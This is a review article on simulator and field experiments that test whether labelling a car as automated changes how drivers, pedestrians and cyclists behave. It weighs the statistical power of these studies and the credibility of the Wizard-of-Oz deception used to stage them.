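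One of the ten patterns was that participants decided to overtake 1.15 seconds faster, on average, than they decided to stay behind. The worked example helps explain this, because evidence for overtaking is strongest at the start, so a driver who hasn't overtaken early is increasingly likely to stay. However, some of the difference may come from the researchers timing overtaking to the moment the participant accelerated hard, and staying behind to the moment the participant began to steer back into the lane.

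The model may also explain part of the braking result. If the car in the example brakes hard from the moment it appears, after one second it is only 2.5 metres further away than it would have been at a steady speed. The drift is then −0.23 instead of −0.40, a small change when the boundaries are 2.8 apart. Many drivers would have decided before the braking made much difference, even if they could see it perfectly.

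### Why the model leaves out the label

Mohammad and colleagues left out of the model both whether the oncoming car was an "AV" or "human-driven" and the order of the sessions, because they had found no evidence in their regression that either mattered. They also pooled everyone's decisions to model an average driver, because they wanted to explain general trends rather than individual differences.

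Leaving the label out was a reasonable way to keep the model simple, but because the researchers never tested a version that included it, the model's good fit isn't further evidence against a label effect. They conclude that future models of overtaking don't necessarily need to distinguish AVs from human-driven cars. That may be true for predicting the average of a group like this one, but a model of individual drivers might still need to distinguish them.

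A version with the label could have been informative, because a label might affect the decision in several ways. A driver who expects an AV to be cautious might be inclined to overtake before seeing the gap, which would shift the starting point. A driver who thinks an AV will brake if necessary might accept a smaller gap, which would lower the 148. A driver unsure what an AV will do might want more evidence before deciding, which would move the boundaries apart. Two of these changes could cancel out in how often people overtake but still change how long they take to decide.

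### Noticing a difference that wasn't there

After the second session, the researchers asked participants whether the "AV" and the "human-driven" car had behaved differently. Participants were "moderately certain" that they had (mean rating 3.1, standard deviation 1.3), although the same programs controlled both cars, with the same mix of steady and braking approaches in each session.

If the scale ran from 1 to 5, like the one for participants' familiarity with AVs, 3.1 is close to the middle. The large standard deviation suggests that participants disagreed, with some fairly sure there was a difference and others fairly sure there wasn't. A good number seem to have thought they saw a difference, but these figures don't show that most did.

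Participants may have relied on their expectations when they couldn't see clearly. Each session contained steady and braking cars in random order, so a participant who expected human drivers to be erratic could easily remember the trials that fitted that belief. Some may also have looked for a difference because they were asked about one. Even so, participants gave each car an average safety rating of 3.9 and overtook both about equally often.

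This shows the risk of relying on what people report. A researcher who only interviewed these drivers might have concluded that AVs and human drivers behave differently on the road, when only the label differed. The answers also suggest that at least some participants paid attention to the label, so the null result is unlikely to mean that nobody noticed it.

### One label per session

Mohammad and colleagues may have made an effect of the label harder to detect by putting all the "AV" trials in one session and all the "human" trials in the other. They did this to make the experiment easier to run. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and after half an hour a participant had already met the same kind of car dozens of times. If the label affected only the first few encounters, the effect would almost disappear in an average over the whole session.

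Participants also knew what kind of car was coming before it appeared, whereas drivers on real roads often find out only when they see it. The researchers acknowledge that this could have kept them from detecting a bias that arises during the decision, and they recommend mixing the two types of car at random in future experiments.

The label also combined the experimenter's performance, the animated driver and the missing roof sensor, so if the researchers had found an effect, they couldn't have said which of these caused it. Some participants might, for example, have reacted to another person in the room pretending to drive towards them, rather than to the idea of a human driver in general.

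### Meeting at a narrow passage

An experiment at the University of Leeds, reported in *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023), avoided some of these problems. It mixed "AV" and "human" trials at random and used cars that looked the same, except that some of the "AVs" had a light display. But an experimenter in the room still pretended to drive in the "human" trials. The 40 drivers, 28 men and 12 women aged 21 to 79, each drove 32 trials.

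In Leeds, the participant and an oncoming car approached a stretch of road where parked cars left room for only one vehicle. At the start of each trial, an on-screen message identified the oncoming car as automated or manually driven. The German test-track study had used a similar situation, but without a human-driven car for comparison.

The researchers told participants that two simulators were linked so that the participant and the experimenter could meet in the same virtual traffic. Such coupled simulators do exist, but here the link was fake. The experimenter sat behind a black curtain and pressed the pedals during the "human" trials so that the participant could hear somebody driving. Software controlled the oncoming car in every trial.

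Under both labels, the oncoming car gave way in half the trials and kept going in the other half. When it gave way, it slowed to a stop 10 metres from the narrow section, and in half of these trials it also moved a metre towards the edge of the road, away from the participant's path. When it kept going, it held its speed and steered into the gap, and in half of these trials it moved a further 0.6 metres towards the participant's side. The researchers call these sideways movements lateral offsets.

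Some of the "AVs" that gave way also had an external band of blue-green light that came on as they began to brake. The researchers had told participants beforehand that this light meant the car would yield.

The 2023 paper covers only the ratings participants gave after each trial for how safe the situation felt, how well they understood the other car and how much they trusted it. Their ratings for the "AV" without a display did not differ significantly from those for the "human-driven" car. When the car gave way, they rated it higher on all three questions if it also moved aside. The display raised their ratings of safety and trust, but it helped them understand the car only when the car did not move aside. Moving aside seems to have made the car's intention clear enough without the display.

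### Who went first?

Li and five colleagues published the driving data two years later in a journal article, which Li reprints in the dissertation *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025). The article describes the same 40 participants and 32 trials as the 2023 paper, so the two papers report one experiment and shouldn't count as independent findings that the label has no effect.

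The table shows how often participants went first when the other car gave way, and how often they successfully gave way when it kept going.

| What the other car did | What the participant did | "AV" with display | "AV" without display | "Human-driven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way, stayed in line | Went first | 78 of 80 (98%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 123 of 160 (77%) |
| Gave way, moved aside | Went first | 80 of 80 (100%) | 77 of 80 (96%) | 150 of 160 (94%) |
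| Kept going, no extra shift | Gave way | – | 149 of 160 (93%) | 147 of 160 (92%) |
| Kept going, moved towards participant | Gave way | – | 130 of 160 (81%) | 130 of 160 (81%) |

The columns for the "AV" without a display and the "human-driven" car give the fairest comparison, because the cars looked and moved the same and only the message on the screen and the sound of the experimenter's pedals differed. When the car gave way, participants went first in 88% of trials with the "AV" and 85% with the "human". If we treat every trial as independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −4 to 9 percentage points. The interval isn't exact, because each person drove many trials, but it shows that this experiment couldn't rule out a modest effect either.

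How the car moved made a much larger difference than the label did. In trials without a display, participants went first 95% of the time when the car moved aside as it slowed, and 78% of the time when it stayed in line. This difference occurred with both labels.

The display also had a clear effect, which can make the statistics misleading. Li reports a significant effect of vehicle type when the car gave way (p < 0.001), but one of the three vehicle types was the "AV" with a display. Participants went first more often because a light signalled that the car would yield, which isn't evidence that they treat AVs differently from human drivers.

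The trials in which the car kept going are a better test of exploitation, because a participant who expected an AV to back down might have driven into the gap and collided with it. Participants failed to give way successfully in 41 of 320 trials with the "AV" and 43 of 320 with the "human", so there is no sign that they challenged the "AV" more often. Not all of these failures were attempts to go first, since some collisions happened because participants stopped too close to the middle of the road. The dissertation reports p = 0.42 for the effect of the label in these trials. The F value beside it, 6.47, would be significant, but its decimal point is probably in the wrong place, given the p-value and the almost equal counts.

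About one in twelve encounters (105 of 1,280) ended in a collision, a far higher rate than in real driving. Li acknowledges that people might drive more cautiously on a real road, where they would feel more at risk.

The label had little effect on timing either. In Li's study, participants began their final acceleration before the narrow section after an average of 6.19 seconds with the "AV" without a display and 6.33 seconds with the "human", a difference well within the uncertainty of the two averages. When the car moved aside, they accelerated after 5.15 seconds, compared with 6.72 when it stayed in line. In trials where the participant gave way, the label again had no significant effect (p = 0.52). The effect of the sideways movement in those trials is unclear because, according to the text, participants braked later when the car moved towards them, but the averages show them braking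 earlier.

### What drivers said about the label

In interviews afterwards, 31 of the 40 participants said that the type of vehicle had not been a major factor in their decisions. When they rated what had helped them decide, 35 called the car's sideways movement important, and only 4 said the same about knowing whether it was an AV. One participant correctly noted that the behaviour "seemed pretty similar from both" types of vehicle.

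Participants may have learned during the experiment that the label didn't help to predict what the car would do. Both types of car gave way half the time, and an attentive participant could notice this within a few trials. Drivers who met an AV once on the way to work would have only their expectations to go on, so the label might matter more. Mohammad and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because their two types of car also behaved identically.

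Li concludes that people will treat AVs like any other car if AVs drive in a socially appropriate way and make their intentions clear. The results fit this conclusion, but they come from only one kind of encounter, with a car that followed a script and could not negotiate.

Eight participants did say that the label had mattered or that they expected different things from AVs and human drivers. Three expected more of AVs, including one who thought they would yield more often than human drivers, though they added that this hadn't much affected their decisions. The other five had more confidence in human drivers. One said, "My initial thought would be that if it's automatic, I should wait." If these drivers acted on their expectations, the three would go ahead of an AV more readily and the five would hold back, so the average for all 40 participants would barely change.

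## Why do some studies find an effect of the label and others none?

Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that looked automated. Mohammad and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in Leeds, found that drivers treated "automated" and "human-driven" cars about the same. All three teams kept the other car's motion the same under both labels, so their results seem to conflict. Other experiments don't resolve this, because some found bolder driving around automated vehicles, some more cautious driving, and some no change.

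The label may affect participants only if they have been told how AVs behave, have seen it for themselves, or already have strong expectations. Alternatively, small samples may make one modest effect look inconsistent across studies.

### Did the researchers say how AVs behave?

Mohammad and colleagues suggested that the results conflict because only some studies gave participants prior information about AVs. They noted that two teams that told participants something about how AVs behave found smaller gaps in front of AVs, while three studies that gave no such information found no difference. Drivers might therefore be reacting to the description of the AV rather than to the AV itself.

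The evidence for this hypothesis is weaker than a count of two studies against three suggests. Two of the three studies without prior information tested pedestrians, and the third, which tested drivers, did find differences under some conditions. The study by Soni and colleagues also gives the hypothesis only weak support, because participants accepted smaller gaps in front of the "AV" even before reading about its abilities. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the other team's finding of smaller gaps.

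In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) tested 17 people in a German driving simulator. At each intersection, the participant waited at a stop sign while cars passed at 50 km/h. The participant could either wait for all the traffic to pass or enter the only gap that was wide enough, which would force the next car to brake. That car was presented as an AV at five intersections in each block and as human-driven at the other five. The researchers told participants beforehand that the AVs were programmed defensively to avoid collisions, although all the cars drove the same way.

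Each participant drove one block with no time limit and one in which they earned extra money for finishing in time. The table shows how often they took the gap.

| Condition | In front of a "human-driven" car | In front of an "AV" |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 34.1% | 27.1% |
| Time limit and bonus | 69.4% | 89.0% |

With the time limit, participants took the gap in front of the AV much more often (p = 0.002). Without it, they took that gap slightly less often, though chance could easily produce a difference of seven points in 170 decisions. The same people had heard the same briefing in both blocks, so the briefing alone didn't make them bolder. If it had an effect, that effect appeared only with a deadline and a cash bonus. The experiment also can't show that the briefing was necessary, because every participant received it.

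The p-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A chi-square test gives about the reported value if it treats the 168 decisions under the time limit as independent, but only 17 people made those decisions. Four participants who always went in front of the AV and never in front of the human-driven car could have produced the whole difference.

*Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022), a later study by several of the same researchers, collected many more decisions. It analysed 12 participants who each made 100 left turns across oncoming traffic. The briefing described AVs as risk-avoiding and quicker to brake than human drivers. Participants earned one euro for each block of ten intersections they finished within five and a half minutes. They accepted a gap half the time when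 it was 3.09 seconds long in front of an AV and 3.08 seconds long in front of a human-driven car. The earlier effect on gap size had disappeared, even though the briefing was much the same and participants were under the same kind of time pressure.

The two tasks differed in one way that might matter. In the 2019 experiment, participants who refused the only usable gap had to wait for the rest of the traffic to pass. In the later experiment, several gaps of different lengths came by at each intersection, so participants had less to gain from forcing an AV to brake.

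Unni and colleagues found that participants were more consistent in front of AVs. Acceptance rose from 5% to 95% over a 0.65-second range of gap lengths for AVs, compared with 4.17 seconds for human-driven cars, which the researchers interpret as greater certainty. These estimates are shaky, because only 15% of the cars were AVs and few gaps were between 3 and 6 seconds long. The researchers could also predict from brain activity which type of car a participant was turning in front of, with 67% accuracy compared with about 50% for guessing. Participants evidently registered some difference between the cars, but part of it may have been colour, because the AVs were always yellow.

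In *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), a study by the British research organisation TRL as part of the GATEway project, all 60 participants also read that AVs avoid risks and obey traffic laws. They then crossed a junction through a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. AVs, marked by a roof sensor, made up either 20% or 80% of the traffic.

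Participants pulled out in front of AVs about as often as AVs came along. They did so in 18% of crossings (20 of 109) when a fifth of the cars were AVs, and in 82% (89 of 108) when four-fifths were. This suggests that they weren't waiting for an AV to exploit, though they could have. Those who pulled out in front of an AV also didn't accept significantly smaller gaps than those who pulled out in front of a human-driven car. TRL warns that this comparison could have missed a small difference, because participants chose which car to pull out in front of and the groups were often very unequal.

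One result from the junction does suggest bolder driving. Participants accepted an average gap of 4.42 seconds when most cars were AVs and 4.62 seconds when few were (p = 0.04), a difference of less than two metres at 20 mph. But if participants were responding to the label, making the roof sensors more conspicuous should also have affected the gaps, and it had no significant effect.

Telling drivers that AVs are cautious is therefore not enough to make them take smaller gaps, but it may matter when they also have a reason to use that information. TRL's participants had no deadline, but a few said they would have pulled out in front of an AV if they had been in a hurry.

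A decisive test would randomise the briefing. One group would read that AVs drive defensively, and the other would read an equally long text on how to recognise an AV that didn't mention how it behaves. Everyone would then meet cars labelled as AVs or as human-driven, in random order. The cars would all move identically, and participants would have a deadline on half of the drives. If the hypothesis is right, the label should change how the first group drives but not the second.

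Testing whether the label effect differs between two groups would take many participants. With 30 participants, Mohammad and colleagues estimated the label effect with a standard error of 0.12 on the log-odds scale. The difference between the effects in two such groups would have a standard error of √2 × 0.12, or 0.17. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.48. For a driver with an even chance of going, that is about 12 percentage points. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people, or about 120 in each group.

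### Recognising an AV and knowing how it drives

Drivers can learn how AVs behave by driving among them, without being told. *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) studied this by varying how the AVs drove and whether participants could recognise them. It is the driver study that Mohammad and colleagues count among those that found no difference.

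Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, describe the design in more detail. The 114 participants each drove in four kinds of simulated traffic. One contained only human-driven cars, and in the others half of the cars were AVs:

| Traffic | Could participants recognise the AVs? | How the AVs drove |
|---|---|---|
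| Human-driven cars only | – | – |
| Mixed | No | Like AVs |
| Mixed | Yes | Like AVs |
| Mixed | Yes | Like human-driven cars |

The meaning of "like AVs" depended on the participant's group. One group met defensive AVs, which stayed 3.5 seconds behind the car in front, another met less defensive AVs, which stayed 1.5 seconds behind, and a third met a mixture. The 2022 publications call the less defensive AVs "aggressive", which is a little misleading because the human-driven cars stayed 0.5 to 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. Participants drove among these cars on a motorway and a regional road before reaching three T-junctions, where they had to join or cross the main road.

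*Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022), the team's conference presentation, reports that when participants could recognise the AVs, their critical gaps were larger in aggressive AV traffic than in defensive AV traffic. The journal article also reports larger gaps with recognisable, aggressive AVs. Drivers were more careful in front of these AVs instead of exploiting them.

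The gaps at the junctions ranged from 3 to 10 seconds whatever the AVs' driving style. Participants therefore probably formed their opinion of the AVs on the way there, and applied it at the junctions when they recognised an AV by its appearance. If so, a label can make people bolder or more careful, depending on what they have seen cars with that label do.

The effects on traffic could be large. In 2025, Reddy and colleagues put their gap-acceptance models into a traffic simulation and found that side-road traffic waited longer as the share of AVs rose. Simulations in which drivers did not adapt underestimated these delays by up to 75%.

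On motorways, marking a car as automated has usually made little difference. Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, describe a simulator experiment that Fuest and colleagues published in 2020. Participants followed a car through roadworks, a traffic jam and a lane change. Unlike the traffic around it, the car always kept strictly to the traffic rules. It sometimes carried a display marking it as automated, but the display had no significant effect on how closely participants followed or how they rated the car's driving. A car that conspicuously obeys every rule may already seem automated, so a display would add little.

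Reddy and colleagues (2025) list this experiment among simulator studies that "in general" observed shorter headways behind AVs, although marking the AVs had no significant effect on headway in this experiment. Part of the apparent conflict in this field comes from reviews that combine the effects of the label with the effects of how the AVs drive.

Ehrhardt and colleagues report that in another simulator experiment from 2022, by Stange and colleagues, a display helped drivers tell which cars were automated but did not change how they drove or rated the traffic. Their average speed did fall when the share of AVs rose, probably because the AVs kept closer to the speed limit. Drivers also followed an AV by less than a second in a larger share of their encounters.

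Ehrhardt and colleagues ran their own experiment in two countries, with 32 participants in Germany and 27 in Britain. Participants first joined a motorway from a slip road while another car approached in the lane they were entering. Further on, they were driving in that lane when a car joined from another slip road. The other car sped up, held its speed or slowed down, and in half the encounters it had a turquoise band of light. The researchers told participants that the light meant an automated system was in full control, but did not describe how such cars drive.

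The light had no significant effect on headway when participants were joining the motorway. When the other car was joining, German participants kept a longer headway if that car had the light (p = 0.003), but the difference was not significant among British participants (p = 0.48). The German result would remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons made across the two countries and two situations. But it comes from only 20 people, because the researchers could calculate headway only when one car ended up directly behind the other. The British comparison had 13 people and could easily have missed the same effect.

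The British participants did rate the joining car as more cooperative when it had the light (p = 0.035). The paper's results section reports this difference for cars that held their speed, but its abstract and discussion report it for cars that slowed down. The follow-up test for cars that held their speed (t = 1.84, with 26 degrees of freedom) gives the reported p = 0.039 only if it is one-sided. An ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.08.

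Ehrhardt's (2025) dissertation, *Please let me merge*, brings together these two experiments and an earlier online video study. Participants rated labelled cars the same as unlabelled ones or more favourably, and the only change in driving was the longer headway in Germany. But the way the other car moved often made a large difference. In both countries, participants much preferred that a merging car slow down and pull in behind them.

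*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also concerns how AVs move. It compared an AV trained on human driving, which responded to the other driver, with one that always yielded and one that never did. Drivers had better experiences and less stress with the responsive AV. All three were AVs, so the label can't explain the difference.

### What drivers expect and what they do

In an experiment where both kinds of car move alike, any label effect has to come from what participants already believe about AVs. When TRL asked participants about this after the GATEway trial, most said the type of car had not affected their decisions, and some had been too busy judging the gap to notice it. A few had felt more confident in front of AVs because they expected them to react faster, avoid collisions or drive at a steadier speed. One woman had looked for AVs at the junction so that she could use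 a smaller gap. Another participant trusted human drivers more.

Many had no clear expectations. One man said, "I don't come across self-driving cars so I wouldn't know how to react." The report quoting him is from 2017, and drivers who meet AVs every day may now have firmer views. Alhuraish and colleagues found in 2026 that drivers in American cities left smaller gaps when cutting in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human-driven ones, though the researchers caution that the longer following distance Waymo's cars keep may have allowed this.

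Some researchers have asked drivers what they would do. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) planned a simulator experiment but, because of COVID-19, showed 36 people recorded drives online instead. Based on a questionnaire, 12 participants were classed as aggressive drivers, 12 as moderate and 12 as defensive. Participants first watched videos of drives behind an AV and behind a human-driven car. In a second set, each video stopped before it was clear what the other car would do, and participants said how they would act, for example whether they would turn left in front of an oncoming car or wait.

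Aggressive drivers were more likely to say they would take advantage of an AV than of a human driver. In the following task, both aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely around AVs to choose behaviour the researchers classed as aggressive, and they felt more anxious and less comfortable. Defensive drivers showed no such differences.

These answers can't isolate a label effect, because the AVs in the videos braked more smoothly and made more defensive decisions than the human-driven cars, and participants may have been responding to that difference. The researchers also defined aggression broadly in the car-following task. Unless participants gave safety as their reason, any choice other than continuing to follow the car counted as aggressive, including changing lanes or overtaking. Someone who would go round a hesitant AV isn't necessarily trying to exploit it.

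Drivers also take no risk when they only say that they would turn in front of an AV. In the brain-imaging experiment by Unni and colleagues, 7 of the 12 participants said afterwards that they had preferred to turn in front of AVs, but the gaps they needed were practically the same for both types of car. Both findings can be true, since a driver could prefer AVs without accepting a smaller gap in front of them.

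In TRL's overtaking task, part of the GATEway trial, participants were behind a slow car on a dual carriageway while two cars came past in the overtaking lane. They could pull into the 24-metre gap between the two cars or wait for both to pass. They pulled into the gap on only 45 of 360 drives, which TRL considered too few for a reliable test. Most participants said the type of car was irrelevant.

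Participants nonetheless pulled in front of the second car more often when it was an AV (36 of 240 drives, 15%) than when it was human-driven (9 of 120, 7.5%). A test that treated every drive as independent would give p = 0.04, but it isn't valid here because each person drove six times, and four people accounted for 19 of the 45 manoeuvres. Without those four, the rate is still higher for AVs (22 of 224) than for human-driven cars (4 of 112). Later papers cite GATEway as having found no effect of labels, which is fair for the junction but leaves out this hint of bolder overtaking.

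Of the four who pulled in most often, only one said the type of car had influenced him. He pulled in on every drive with an AV and on neither drive with a human-driven car. He had noticed that the AVs "dropped back when you pull out". Both types slowed down when someone pulled in, but he never saw the human-driven car do this because he never pulled in on those drives.

A favourable view of AVs doesn't reliably lead to bolder driving either. The German participants in the slip-road experiment had a more positive attitude to automated driving than the British ones (5.3 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), but the Germans kept further from the labelled car.

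### Could the conflict be due to chance?

Even if the label had the same modest effect everywhere, some studies could find it and others miss it. Suppose the label changes a driver's chance of going by five percentage points. In an experiment as precise as the one by Mohammad and colleagues, the standard error is about three points for a driver with an even chance of going, so an estimate has to reach almost six points to be significant. Researchers would detect the five-point effect only about 39% of the time, so they would typically miss it in six of ten identical experiments.

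The experiments that did find an effect would also overestimate it, because only estimates above the true value would be significant. Smaller experiments overestimate more, so the 20-point difference that Trende and colleagues found among 17 people is probably too high, even if hurried drivers do prefer to merge in front of AVs.

Researchers who measure many outcomes are more likely to find an effect by chance. At its junction, TRL analysed eight outcomes: which cars participants pulled out in front of, the gaps they accepted, how hard they accelerated, how often they started and stopped again, and their ratings of safety, comfort, frustration and difficulty. If nothing affected these outcomes and they were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The 0.2-second difference in accepted gaps (p = 0.04) could well be due to chance. Multiple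 testing is a less convincing explanation for the smaller gaps that Soni and colleagues found, because p = 0.001 would remain significant after correcting for their seven measures.

If some drivers become bolder around AVs and others more careful, the average response depends on whom the researchers recruited. TRL's participants had a mean age of 48 and described themselves as patient and careful, while Trende and colleagues' participants had a mean age of 26. If Ma and Zhang are right that aggressive drivers respond to AVs and defensive ones don't, the two samples could give different results in the same experiment.

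However, individual differences are easy to overestimate. The differences that Mohammad and colleagues observed are based on about 60 decisions per participant for each type of car. For someone who overtakes half the time, the difference between two sets of 60 decisions has a standard error of up to nine percentage points. Even if the label affected nobody, some participants would seem clearly bolder in front of AVs and others more cautious. Researchers could check by inviting the same people back. If the differences are real, those who were bolder in front of AVs the first time should be bolder again.

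The table compares the main studies. If prior information explained their conflicting results, drivers would have driven more boldly in all the studies that told them how AVs behave, and in none of the others.

| Study | Label | Prior information about AV behaviour | Measure | Result for the "AV" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues | Roof sensor, sticker | None before the first "AV" runs | Critical gap | Smaller |
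| Trende and colleagues, no time limit | Briefing | Defensive | Gaps taken | No clear difference |
| Trende and colleagues, time limit | Briefing | Defensive | Gaps taken | More |
| Unni and colleagues | Yellow car, no visible driver | Defensive, brakes faster | Gap accepted half the time | Same |
| TRL, junction | Roof sensor | Risk-averse, law-abiding | Accepted gap | No significant difference |
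| TRL, overtaking | Roof sensor | Risk-averse, law-abiding | Pulling in front | More often, but not tested |
| Reddy and colleagues | Recognisable AVs | None, but drove among them first | Critical gap | Larger with "aggressive" AVs |
| Ehrhardt and colleagues, Germany | Light band | None | Headway to joining car | Longer |
| Ehrhardt and colleagues, Britain | Light band | None | Headway to joining car | No significant difference |
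| Mohammad and colleagues | Roof sensor, staged driver | None | Overtaking | No significant difference |
| Ma and Zhang | Colour, announcement | Told of abilities, watched AVs drive | Stated choice | Bolder among aggressive drivers |

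## Does the deception work, and what problems does it bring?

Every comparison of labels so far depends on participants believing something false about who was driving. If they didn't believe it, a finding of no difference is weak evidence about how people treat AVs. A finding of a difference may also be weak evidence if participants believed the deception but worked out what the researchers were looking for. Much of the evidence on the deception comes from studies of pedestrians and cyclists, because researchers have examined it more closely there than in studies of drivers.

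### Hiding the driver

The most common disguise in the pedestrian studies is a costume that makes the driver look like an empty car seat. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues built theirs from wire mesh and papier-mâché and covered it with an ordinary seat cover. The driver looked out through see-through black fabric around his head and steered from the bottom of the wheel in black gloves. The team added fake sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers to a Volkswagen e-Golf and drove it up to pedestrians and cyclists on the Stanford campus. Of the 30 people they interviewed afterwards, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, 4 weren't sure and 2 hadn't noticed.

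In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) used a similar costume in a Toyota Yaris. They first had 37 cyclists ride past the car four times without telling them that it might be automated. The driver wore the costume on two of the four passes, but only 11 cyclists (30%) mentioned a missing driver in the interview afterwards. The researchers then told them about the two versions and asked them to call out whether they saw a driver. The cyclists were right on 127 of 136 passes and called "No driver" on 64 of the 68 passes with the costume.

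The costume therefore fooled nearly everyone who looked for a driver, at least in a car moving at 10 km/h. But many people don't look, or don't think an empty seat is worth mentioning. A driver meeting a car at 40 km/h has less time to look than these cyclists had, so in a driver study a costume alone would probably be a poor way to show that the car is automated.

Someone who reports an empty driver's seat may not have been able to see into the car. Berge and colleagues describe an earlier pedestrian study in which 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% noticed the driver when he was in plain view, probably because of glare on the windscreen. In that study, "no driver" often meant only that the participant couldn't see one. The cyclists' mistakes were split almost evenly between missing a driver who was there (5) and reporting one who wasn't (4), which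 suggests that they could see into the car.

### A driver in plain view

The driver in Soni and colleagues' study was visible and only kept his hands low on the wheel, so their story was that the Prius drove itself with a person in the driver's seat. This was plausible in 2020, when most people who had seen a self-driving car had seen one with a safety driver. But participants could have thought that software was driving while the man supervised, that the car had the software but he had switched it off, or that the sticker was a prop.

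The participants who felt safe because the man in the driver's seat could take over apparently believed that a computer was driving, when in fact he was. An empty seat might have made them more cautious, because nobody could step in, or bolder, because they would have been surer that a computer was driving.

The dummy steering wheel that Habibovic and colleagues used on pedestrians had a different problem. When the man behind it read a newspaper, most pedestrians took him for a careless driver and felt unsafe. They did not think the car was automated. The researchers later left his seat empty, with the real driver still visible on the other side of the car, and some pedestrians could not understand that the car was supposed to be in automated mode. The researchers still consider the deception successful because they report that all 13 pedestrians believed they were meeting an AV, but this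 is hard to reconcile with these reactions. Nobody did, however, suspect that the steering wheel was a dummy.

### Noticing the label and believing it

A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed and believed what the experimenters told them. Noticing and believing need separate questions. Soni and colleagues asked participants after their first "AV" run whether they had recognised the AV, and asked again at the end whether they had had any difficulty. All of them said they could tell the two versions apart by the roof sensor and sticker. Participants who noticed the sensor and sticker but didn't believe the vehicle was automated could have given the same answer.

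The table shows what researchers have reported about belief.

| Study | Participants | What they reported about belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | 30 interviewed passers-by | 26 thought the car was self-driving, 2 were unsure, 2 did not |
| Habibovic and colleagues | 13 pedestrians | All said to have believed it, though some were confused by the empty seat |
| Berge and colleagues | 37 cyclists | Not counted, but the researchers' impression was that most believed it |
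| Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues | 24 drivers | None suspected a person in the driver's seat, a few wondered about remote control |
| Soni and colleagues | 18 drivers | Only whether they could tell the versions apart |
| Mohammad and colleagues | 30 drivers | No question about belief reported |

Berge and colleagues also collected belief rates, the share of participants who believed the deception, from eleven earlier Wizard-of-Oz studies. The rates were 97% to 100% in three studies and 60% to 88% in seven. The remaining study, in which the wizard controlled the car from the passenger seat, had a rate of 40%. Berge and colleagues suggest that the rates depend on factors such as how modern the car looks. Researchers therefore can't assume that a cover story will work because a similar one worked in another study.

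How researchers question people also affects how many say the car was driving itself. Rothenbücher and colleagues first asked open questions about what people had observed, then how they thought the car was moving, and only then whether it was moving on its own. This order lets people mention self-driving before the interviewer does, but the last question still encourages a yes. People who stopped to be interviewed may also have been more interested in the car than those who walked on. Twenty-six people thought the car was self-driving but only 24 were sure it had no driver, so the stickers and sensors must have persuaded at least two people who were not sure the driver's seat was empty.

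In the reverse design, participants have to believe that a human is driving the car. Mohammad and colleagues had the experimenter pretend to drive within sight of the participant, who met the "human-driven" car about 65 times. The car always appeared just as the participant steered out to look, and it repeated a few programmed approaches. An observant participant could also have noticed that the experimenter's movements didn't match the car's. Participants were asked whether the two cars had behaved differently, but their answers don't show whether they believed the act. Someone who had seen through it could still have said yes, thinking the researchers had programmed the two cars differently.

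Disbelief matters most for studies that found no effect, because it dilutes any real effect. Suppose labelling a car as automated changes the behaviour of people who believe the label by 10 percentage points and doesn't affect anyone else. If 60% of participants believe it, the average change is only 6 points, and the researchers need 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many participants as they would if everyone believed the label to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

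In the overtaking experiment, the effect of the "human" label could have been anywhere from a 3-point decrease to a 9-point increase. If only 60% of participants believed the label, the range for those who did would be about a 5-point decrease to a 15-point increase. The null result would then not rule out quite a large effect on participants who believed it.

If some of Soni and colleagues' participants doubted the story, their doubt would have weakened the average effect, so it can't explain why the study found smaller gaps. In that case, the effect on those who believed it was probably larger than the average.

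Leaving out the people who say they didn't believe the story could bias the results. Sceptics may know more about cars or computers than the others, so the remaining group would be less typical of drivers. Someone who hears afterwards that a person was driving may also claim to have suspected it all along, so it is better to ask before revealing the trick. It is also better to report the results both with and without the sceptics.

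### Driving the same way every time

A wizard has to drive consistently as well as stay hidden. Bengler, Omozik and Müller require that one wizard can reproduce a set driving style at different times, and that different wizards can reproduce it too (in *Understanding Human Behaviour in Complex Systems*, conference proceedings edited by de Waard, Toffetti and colleagues, 2020). Otherwise, two groups of participants may react differently just because they experienced different driving.

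In *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles*, Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2019) tested how well a driver hidden behind a seat cover could repeat set courses in front of pedestrians. The driver found complex courses harder to follow and had particular trouble slowing down to stop at an exact point. Pedestrians understood what the car was going to do 98% of the time when its course met certain criteria, but only 26% of the time when it was ambiguous. The researchers conclude that wizards are suitable for comparing very different ways of driving, but not slight differences in speed or acceleration.

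This limitation can matter even when researchers want the driving to be the same in every condition. A wizard usually knows which condition he is in, because he has to put on a costume or hide his hands, and he may drive more gently when he is supposed to be a computer. To guard against this, Soni and colleagues used one driver and fixed speeds, recorded his speed and position with GPS, and discarded any run in which other traffic affected his speed.

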